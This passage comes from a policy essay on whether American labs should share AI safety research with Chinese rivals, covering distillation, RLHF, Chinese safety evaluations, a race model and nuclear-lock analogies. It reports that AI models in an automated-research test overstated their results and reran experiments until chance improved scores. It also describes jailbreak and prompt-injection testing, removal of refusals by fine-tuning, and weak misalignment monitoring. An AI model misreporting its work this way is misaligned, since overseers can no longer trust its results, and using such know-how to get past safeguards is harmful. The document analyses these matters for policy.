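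Evaluations can have a similar effect. A lab with a working GRPO pipeline can use an automatically scored test of cyber skills as a training environment. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 training environments for V3.2, so one more would hardly matter, but a large set of hard, well-made cyber tasks could save a strong lab months of work. The sender can reduce this risk by sharing the test's design and how to interpret the results but withholding the tasks.

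Other techniques add little to post-training skill. A filter that blocks dangerous requests works alongside the model and doesn't improve its reasoning. Advice on how to report accidents, or on who should be able to stop a release, doesn't affect training. Interpretability is harder to classify. Developers may use a method for spotting deceptive reasoning only to learn that something is wrong, but they could also reward the model for avoiding whatever the method detects. That might make the model more reliable or teach it to hide its deceptive reasoning.

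For a recipient with strong post-training, the spillover thus depends more on whether a technique supplies something the lab is short of than on whether it counts as "alignment" or "evaluation". Chinese labs have plenty of algorithms but are shorter of computing power and of reliable reward signals for tasks that no program can check.

### Learning from a competitor's model

A lab can also train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation, and so acquire skills it has neither read about nor discovered. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this as a form of synthetic data. "Distillation" once had the narrower meaning of training a weaker model to match all the probabilities a stronger one assigned, not just the text it produced.

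DeepSeek's own experiments show how well distillation can work. It trained one copy of a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba with large-scale reinforcement learning, and another on answers from R1. On the 2024 contest problems, the first copy scored 47% and the second 72.6%. The labs and models were all Chinese, so there was no dispute about access. DeepSeek concluded that distillation takes little compute and works well for smaller models, but that going beyond the best existing models still requires stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

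American companies reported large-scale distillation of their models in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later told American lawmakers about a bigger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Lawfare reported that this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, and that Anthropic warned it would help Chinese companies match the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview sooner.

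The totals differ greatly between companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by an American think tank, collects Anthropic's figures, which are minimums and cover different periods:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are few compared with the about 800,000 examples it used to train smaller models on R1's answers. If well chosen, the exchanges could help with a particular skill, but they are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's progress as a whole. MiniMax depended on Claude more closely. It reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

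In September Anthropic widened its accusations to seven China-based labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi, according to ThePrint. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of its distillation cases involved the company's strongest class of models. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory, also in September, accusing six Chinese firms of making distillation the core of their development rather than a supplement to it, probably with their government's awareness.

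The agencies' evidence for this is weaker than their wording suggests. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale doesn't show how much the campaigns improved a model. Their timeline is also puzzling. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong.

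China rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. In a commentary on an earlier White House memo about distillation, Fudan University (2026) interpreted the American aim as keeping access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

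Some observers outside both governments think distillation helps but is not essential. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, argues that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them. SCSP, which wants stronger countermeasures, accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains and that test scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation. The technical reports support this view. A lab doesn't design a new reinforcement-learning system by copying answers, but copying may give it a better starting point.

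If a technique's effects show in a model's answers, a sender can treat distillation as an addition to r. Suppose the recipient in the middle has a 4% chance each month of discovering such a technique and a further 6% chance of getting an equally good result by distillation. The possibility of distillation cuts the months gained from a transfer from 11.7 to 5.8. If American labs then stopped distillation, the same transfer would again give away 11.7 months, twice as much. The agencies advise companies to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Officials who expect such measures to work should not also excuse a transfer by arguing that the rival could distil the result.

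Distillation may be difficult to stop. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. A lab that distils from a downloaded model doesn't need an account with an American company.

### Would someone else have developed RLHF?

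RLHF is the best-documented case of a safety technique with a large capability spillover, and the people involved have argued in public about whether others would soon have developed it. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he wanted a basic method working before he tackled harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defended this choice two months after ChatGPT's release.

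He argued that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, because developers could get most of the benefit by training a model to imitate good answers, and could patch obvious faults in other ways. RLHF was becoming more important with time, but that also made it "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". He also expected safety research to contribute only a small share of all capability progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

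Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on the post. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. He also didn't think others would have developed RLHF anyway. No other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by then, apart from Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI.

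Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a convenient chat assistant that anyone could try, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought people would have realised this soon anyway, probably with GPT-4, and that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without the safety researchers. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, so his example didn't show what a purely commercial lab would have done.

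Two comparisons offer some evidence of how good the alternatives to RLHF were, but neither is conclusive. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on answers that reviewers rated highly, and its successor with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences between the two. Other readers found the newer model much better at conversation, though OpenAI may have improved it in other ways too. Habryka pointed to the early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users. He believed it was trained with the best available method short of RLHF, and thought it commercially unviable. This would be strong evidence for his side, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

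When the two put numbers on their views, they were closer than they had sounded. Christiano thought that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated a delay of eight to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building more general AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his figures RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks.

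They were estimating how far RLHF had brought forward AI as a whole, which is different from G, the number of months gained on RLHF itself. Safety researchers could have brought RLHF forward by a year but AI in general by only a week, in which case G would be 12 and c, the harm of each month, would be small. Christiano argued both that others would have developed RLHF anyway, which is a claim about G, and that it made little difference to the models, which is a claim about c.

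In the same discussion, another reader objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," and added that in most of science this is the main kind of effect that anything has. The reply is sound, but by the same reasoning the spillover matters too, and his argument depends largely on the work being done differently. If safety researchers developed RLHF first and used it to study harder problems, they gained something that a commercial lab's later version would not have provided.

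Events since 2023 have supported parts of both positions. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, which trains on people's choices more simply, without a separate scoring model. This suggests that RLHF in its original form was replaceable, although they derived their method from RLHF and might not have found it otherwise. Then reasoning models made reinforcement learning central to AI progress, which neither Christiano nor Habryka had discussed at length. R1-Zero learned from checkable answers rather than people's preferences, but DeepSeek trained it with a variant of PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI's RLHF work had made standard for language models. If RLHF gave labs a head start in using reinforcement learning on language models, its spillover was larger than a comparison of chatbots would suggest. But OpenAI had developed PPO for robots and games, and even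 without RLHF, someone would probably have tried it on mathematics problems before long.

China's response to RLHF is a useful guide to how a rival treats a published technique. OpenAI published its method for GPT-3 in March 2022. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot, which it said used RLHF, in March 2023, a year after the paper but only three and a half months after ChatGPT. The delay was probably due more to Baidu not realising how valuable the method would be than to its engineers struggling to understand it. Recognising the value of new knowledge is the first part of absorptive capacity as Cohen and Levinthal define it. An American engineer who had convinced Baidu of the method's value in the spring of 2022 could have brought its chatbot forward by months, without revealing anything that wasn't in the paper. The formula assumes that a recipient starts absorbing a technique as soon as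 it is published. Where the recipient hasn't noticed the technique's value, officials should replace the publication date with the date on which it would have noticed.

### Can AI rediscover a technique?

If AI systems could reinvent training methods on their own, a rival with good models and enough chips would need few people to discover them, and r would rise for every technique. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this for Epoch AI. They chose a recent paper on self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that improved on a strong existing one by as much as SDPO had. Each model had 3,000 hours on an AI chip and no internet access, and had to do everything from proposing ideas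 to analysing the results.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous count, but slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol apparently developed the method by adapting older ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more successful and more original than they were. A lab that relied on such systems would need its own experts to check every result.

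The task was easier for newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but no model matched the original result. Knowing about the technique helped, but the models still had trouble making it work, like the laser builders who had only the written sources.

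The experiment is some evidence that AI alone would not yet give a rival a high r for new training methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result when it gave models such as Fable 5, Sol and Kimi K3 a research task without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best ones combined elements similar to those already published.

One technique is a small sample, though, and SDPO is an unusual target because Owen and Bye chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human teams would also fail to match it with the same chips and no hints. In practice, a rival's engineers would work alongside the AI, could read related papers, and might know that a competitor had found something. They might also accept a different method that worked almost as well. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier, so their result may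 not hold for long.

AI seems better at applying known methods than at inventing new ones. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes Locus, a system from the start-up Intology that scored 44.7% on a test of how well AI can improve an open-weight model. No other AI agent had scored as high, and with much more computing power Locus also beat the human baseline.

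People with better AI tools also work faster. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Chinese labs have strong models of their own. The American agencies also say MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its internal software work despite the restrictions.

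AI could make a transfer more valuable by helping the recipient absorb techniques faster, or less valuable by helping it discover them itself. If AI made the lab in the middle absorb techniques 1.8 times as fast but didn't help it discover any, the lab would gain 13.3 months from a transfer instead of 11.7. If AI sped up discovery by the same factor, the lab would gain only 9.4 months. On present evidence, the first case looks closer to the truth for new training methods. AI assistance may therefore make transfers more valuable to a mid-level rival until models can discover more techniques themselves.

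AI may also speed up the discovery of capability uses more than the discovery of safety uses. In Epoch AI's experiment, a model could measure whether its method improved the score, but nobody has an equally simple score for whether a model would behave well when no one is watching. If AI doubled r for the capability use of a technique and left r for the safety use at 0.04, a transfer would give the lab in the middle 7.2 months of capability and 11.7 months of safety. Provided that the lab used the technique for safety, the transfer would be worthwhile as long as a month of capability did less than 1.6 times as much harm as a month of safety did good.

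## Would the rival use the research to make its AI safer?

A lab that receives a safety technique may use it only to improve its products, or may not use it at all. The net-value formula assumes that the recipient will adopt the technique for safety. If the probability of this is q, the expected benefit shrinks to q × s × G(safety use), while the harm from the capability spillover stays the same. Suppose a month of safety is worth 8 units, a month of capability does 5 units of harm, and the transfer brings both forward by 11.7 months. The transfer is worth +35 if adoption is certain and −12 if the probability is 50%. It breaks even at 62.5%.

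A transfer also does no good if the recipient already uses the technique or the technique doesn't reduce risk in practice. The sender therefore needs to know what the recipient's developers do now, why they don't do more, and how well the technique works.

### What Chinese institutes and companies already do

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports the results of testing 18 language models for severe risks. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the others came from American companies and the French company Mistral. The tests covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. In one biology test, models had to find the errors in laboratory protocols. In the self-replication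 test, an agent had to copy its own parameters and code to another machine and get the copy running without human help.

The lab sorted the results using a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. A "yellow line" gives early warning of a risk and a "red line" marks an intolerable outcome. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

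| Risk | Shanghai AI Lab's finding, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception, self-replication | Some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion | Most models crossed it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule out that most had crossed it |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to have worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, says the lab identified biological and chemical risks in most models, but the lab itself said it would need more detailed work to make that claim.

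Shanghai AI Lab ran some of its capability tests with Inspect, a free testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. The lab got Inspect from public sources, so a government would have gained nothing by sending it privately. The lab is also developing its own methods. Its February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, added harder cyber scenarios, tested ways to reduce the risks, and studied how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, introduced another set of frontier-risk tests the same month. Several Chinese groups are working on evaluations, so r for a new evaluation is probably higher than the small number of safety researchers would suggest.

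The companies' conduct is better evidence that safety research is being adopted than an institute's tests, because an institute can test a model without its developer changing anything. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance.

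Z.ai went further when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the danger of misuse, it first had selected security partners test the model, then let more people use it through Z.ai's servers, and published the parameters only after its safety evaluations. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of staged release for models in the yellow zone. They also advise developers to set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

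### How well the safeguards hold

The outside evidence on Chinese safeguards is less favourable. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* cites US government research in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. When testers used standard jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals, it gave harmful answers 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models.

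For the first figure, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and placed hostile instructions where the agents would come across them, to see whether they would abandon the user's task. For the second, testers openly asked for harmful help. The second figure, 94%, is easier to interpret than the first, a ratio of 12, which could mean 1% against 12% or 8% against 96%. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 also found that model's safeguards easy to get past.

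These results are compatible with Shanghai AI Lab's finding that no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, because a model can agree to help an attacker and still be too weak to help much. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the British and American cyber tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Those scores measure skill and don't show how readily Kimi K3 would help an attacker. Weak safeguards become more dangerous as Chinese models grow more capable.

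Better refusal training would do least for open-weight models, because users can undo it. Tse and colleagues write that training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to remove the refusals, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Further training on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after training on as few as ten unrelated examples. A filter that screens requests works only if the person running the model leaves it on. If an American lab gave Z.ai its best filters, the filters could protect people who use GLM on Z.ai's servers and stop some careless misuse elsewhere, but they would not stop a determined attacker with a downloaded copy.

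Removing dangerous material from the data before initial training holds up much better than training a model to refuse. Models that never learned the material resist later attempts to train it in, and the studies that Tse and colleagues cite found no loss on unrelated tasks. But an attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and researchers don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities. If the rival releases its models' weights, help with choosing what to remove would probably reduce risk more than help with refusals.

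### Is the obstacle knowledge or incentives?

A transfer can help a lab that doesn't know how to make its models safer, but it does much less for one that knows how and would rather spend the time and computing power on something else.

Chinese companies know how to train a model to refuse requests. Chinese regulators have long required them to keep politically sensitive answers out of their products, and *America and China Can Make AI Safer* argues that both regulators and companies focused on this "content security" at the expense of other dangers. This suggests that companies build the safeguards the state demands. But political refusals may be as easy to bypass as other refusals, so they are poor evidence that the companies could train a model to keep refusing when attacked.

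Z.ai, at least, already knows the public research. Its framework with Concordia AI cites work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on removing dangerous training data, measuring worst-case misuse and making safeguards harder to strip out. Sending Z.ai those papers would save it no time. The framework also describes durable safeguards for open-weight models as an unsolved technical problem. Z.ai does lack knowledge there, but no sender has it either.

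Shared knowledge may help most with testing. The *Foreign Affairs* essay says China lacks America's technical infrastructure for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks, and proposes that the two countries discuss how to organise tests. They could compare ways of setting up red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, and of running laboratory studies that use harmless stand-ins to measure whether AI helps people make dangerous substances. They would withhold the specific attacks and the biological details. The essay would also allow talks about filters and usage limits, but not about methods that need access to a model's inner workings, which rules out much interpretability research. The work in Shanghai and Beijing suggests the claim about infrastructure is somewhat too strong, although a few institutes publishing tests falls far short of every developer running them before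 release.

Better techniques can reduce the computing power that safety measures need. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model, and a later version cut this to about 1%. A lab that is short of chips might use the later version but not the first. The sender should therefore estimate q for the version it would hand over, taking into account the computing power that version needs.

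Competition can make even an inexpensive safeguard unattractive if it delays a release. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which people raced an opponent and chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Participants didn't risk losing a company or facing a regulator, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a real lab would skip safety measures. But it does suggest that a lab trying to catch up may leave a safety method unused because of what its competitors are doing, even if it understands the method well.

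If incentives are the obstacle, changing them can be worth more than sharing research. For example, suppose a technique is already public and will stay useful for 24 months. The middle lab in the earlier comparison needs four months to absorb it, which leaves 20 months of possible use. Sending the lab the technique gains nothing because it is already public. Raising the chance that the lab adopts it for safety from 50% to 80% gains six months of safety use on average, with no spillover if the lab already uses the technique in its products.

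The Chinese government can change these incentives. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the drafting of a national AI safety governance framework (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One of the two bodies that released the framework, which also writes many of China's technical AI standards, issued a third version in September 2026. The framework is only guidance, but if a test became part of a binding standard, companies would have to run it. An American government that wanted Chinese labs to use an evaluation might do better to explain it to the people who write the standards than to a single company.

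China has tightened its rules after foreign criticism before. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing outlawed such editing without authorisation and required central approval for human gene-editing research. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, many of China's rules now match those in Europe and North America, at least on paper. Chinese scientists already had information about the dangers, but the outcry changed what the government would allow.

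A sender could also make research part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides prefer it to a race. The sender might then share research that the recipient wants mainly for its capability value, because the recipient's restraint is worth more to the sender than what it gives up. The net-value formula only subtracts capability value, so it leaves out this benefit.

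The sender still has to find out whether the recipient kept its side, or used the technique at all. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. It also found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. If that is right, safer Chinese models would directly protect American users, and s is higher for the United States than if the only danger were an accident in China.

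### Safer systems in riskier roles

A technique can work as intended and still make the world more dangerous if people respond to the added safety by taking more risks. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and RAND's comparison with "seatbelts and brakes" is an example. RAND warns that unreliable military systems could start a crisis, that China could become a stronger competitor by using AI in more important jobs, and that it could come to depend on AI where a failure would cause a catastrophe beyond its borders. RAND adds that even cooperation on risk-management procedures, which gives away little technology, could have some of these effects.

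The rules in Z.ai's framework would let a version of this happen. They base the decision to release a model on the risk that remains after safeguards, which depends on how long those safeguards will survive. A new safeguard could move a model from the yellow zone to the green one, and the developer would then publish parameters it would otherwise have withheld. People would get a useful model at little risk if the safeguard were as durable as the developer thought, but otherwise the developer would have released a dangerous model it couldn't recall. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that current tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Anyone who gives an open-weight developer a new safeguard should therefore also give it the strongest known attacks on that safeguard.

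### A model of safety in a race

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, work out when risk compensation outweighs the direct benefit of a safety improvement. Two states compete to be the first to gain a lasting advantage from a new technology. In each period, they go through these steps:

1. Each state sees how much both know about the technology, on a scale from 1 to 3.
2. Each decides whether to wait or to deploy, and can choose any version up to the limit of its knowledge. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race.
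3. A deployment may win, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states. The chance of disaster is δ₀ if a state deploys the most powerful version it can, and a smaller δ₁ if it deploys a version one level below that.
4. If nobody has won and no disaster has happened, each state has some chance of moving up a level of knowledge.

A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call e the *enmity* between the states. Because e lies between 0 and 1, losing is always better than a disaster, but when e is 0.9, losing is nearly as bad.

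Improving safety in this model means lowering δ₀, which makes each reckless deployment less dangerous but also tempts states to be reckless. With the settings from Stafford and colleagues' charts and e at 0.3, two cautious states level at 2 can each expect a payoff of about −0.22. If one of them switches to its most powerful version, the race almost always ends at once, in victory or disaster, and that state's expected payoff is about −(δ₀ + 0.01). Switching therefore becomes the better choice once δ₀ falls below about 21%. Raising e to 0.6 makes losing worse, which raises this threshold to about 34%.

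The table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster when one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, calculated with the same settings. Where the model has several stable outcomes, the figure is for the safest one.

| Risk of disaster per reckless deployment (δ₀) | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
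| 6% | 6% | 6% |

Suppose safety researchers cut δ₀ from 25% to 15%. If enmity is 0.6, both states were already deploying recklessly, and the overall risk falls from 27% to 16%. If enmity is 0.3, they were holding back, and the same cut raises the risk from 4% to 16%. Even when enmity is 0.6, an improvement can increase the risk, since cutting δ₀ from 40% to 25% raises it from 8% to 27%. Once both states are deploying recklessly at every stage, any further improvement reduces the risk.

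Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to make a large difference. Researchers could also work on the safety of a less powerful version of the technology, so that states have a reason to choose it. However, waiting reduces the number of months gained by sharing, and the recipient may discover the half-finished technique on its own in the meantime.

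In the model, capability spillover can also lower or raise the risk of a shared disaster. A hostile state that is behind but still capable enough to win may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and has less reason to gamble. With enmity at 0.9, slow learning and technology that usually fails harmlessly, the overall risk can be about 41% while one state trails and 7% when the two are level. In such a case, spillover that helped the rival catch up would make a shared disaster less likely, though it would also make the sender more likely to lose. With moderate enmity, or a rival too weak to have much chance, catching up raises the risk instead.

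The results hold under several changes to the model, such as adding more racers or making a disaster hurt mainly the state that caused it. But the model simplifies a good deal by assuming that states know exactly how dangerous each version is and how far their rival has got. Nobody has measured e for the United States and China either. The percentages in the table help show how the two effects work against each other, but they are not estimates of the danger from AI.

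In this model, much depends on whether the recipient already uses the kind of system that the technique would make safer. Chinese companies already offer chatbots and agents to millions of people, and many release their models' parameters. Better protection against jailbreaks on their own servers is unlikely to lead them to release much that they would otherwise have withheld, so most of its safety benefit should remain. By contrast, major powers have so far held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly because they fear mistakes. A technique that made such weapons somewhat more reliable might remove one of the reasons for restraint.

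### How good is the sender's own safety research?

American labs can offer measured improvements against misuse, but much less against *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but more because its models had limited capabilities than because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw non-public examples that led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

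METR published the review in October. It was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut passages, but it made no cuts and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues judged one company's evidence at one time, and another lab may have better methods that it hasn't disclosed. Still, Anthropic is a leading developer and publishes more about safety than most. If its alignment training can't yet explain why its own models pose little risk, an American government can't assume the same training would make a Chinese model safe.

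This lowers s for alignment techniques today, even if the recipient adopts them at once. It also makes capability spillover more worrying. If limited capability is the main protection against misalignment, a transfer that makes the recipient's models more capable weakens that protection and substitutes a less proven one. Chinese models that are less capable than American ones have more of this protection to lose. A method for detecting misalignment would be better to share than a training method meant to prevent it, provided the recipient uses it to decide when to stop, rather than training its models to pass.

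## What happened when rivals shared nuclear safety technology?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of a state deciding whether to make a rival's dangerous technology safer. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, the United States considered sharing safety technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia, and gave some much more than others. Some of these cases also provide evidence of what the rival did without American help.

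### How a coded lock works

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It blocks the electrical signals needed to arm the weapon and set off the explosives around its core. The crew holding the weapon doesn't know the code until the national leadership sends it with a launch order. Once the crew enters the code, the lock lets the signals through. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes, and a thief would have to take the warhead apart to bypass them.

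The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons came from a worry about America's own weapons. Around 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited NATO bases in Europe and saw allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, guarded by one American soldier with a rifle. He took the problem to engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, who developed a lock. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

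A PAL stops a thief or a rogue officer from firing a weapon, but it doesn't prevent an explosion in a fire or a plane crash. To prevent that, designers use "insensitive" explosives that are hard to set off by accident. They also aim for *one-point safety*, which means that a detonation at any single point in the explosives produces no significant nuclear yield. Both measures affect the warhead's design, so explaining them to a rival may reveal far more than explaining a simple lock.

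### Four recipients

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four American decisions about sharing such technology in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

| Recipient | Offered | Withheld | Existing skill | Without American help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Detailed designs | Advanced weapons programme | Probably locks of its own, date unknown |
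| China, 1990–99 | Help with guarding and tracking nuclear material | Locks, warhead safety | Able designers, few tests | Possibly locks from Russia |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Training and security equipment | Locks | New, small arsenal | Locks of its own |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Money, equipment and joint work on security | Warhead designs | Similar to the American labs | Enough knowledge, too little money |

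The United States gave up almost nothing by telling the Soviet Union about PALs, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union had relied on special units to guard its warheads, which were often stored apart from the missiles, and it later fitted coded locks. Nobody has established whether the speech led it to do so sooner, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want locks, including worries about disloyal officers.

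Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani warhead. Over the next few years the United States spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training for Pakistan, but it didn't share its coded warhead locks, known as PALs. One obstacle was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. Pakistani officials have since said that they developed coded locks of their own. If so, sharing PALs would have given Pakistan such locks only a few years sooner, although the American ones might have been better.

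Russia already had locks, and its scientists knew how to look after warheads and plutonium, but the state struggled to pay those scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. American money probably made more difference than American knowledge, so the number of months by which Russia got a technique sooner would be a poor measure of what American help achieved.

### When the idea alone is enough

Ding attributes the pattern largely to the technology's complexity. A capable state could build a simple device after hearing the concept. Complex devices also required tacit knowledge, so engineers from both sides had to work together for a long time and trust each other. The early PALs were fairly simple, but by the 1990s the locks were closely tied to the rest of the warhead. An American engineer could hardly help install one without learning about the recipient's design and revealing something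 about America's own.

Fear of back doors gave recipients another reason to refuse finished devices. A Pakistani general who was offered an American lock had to consider that it might contain a hidden way for the Americans to disable the weapon. A state that is given only the concept avoids this danger but has to engineer the lock itself.

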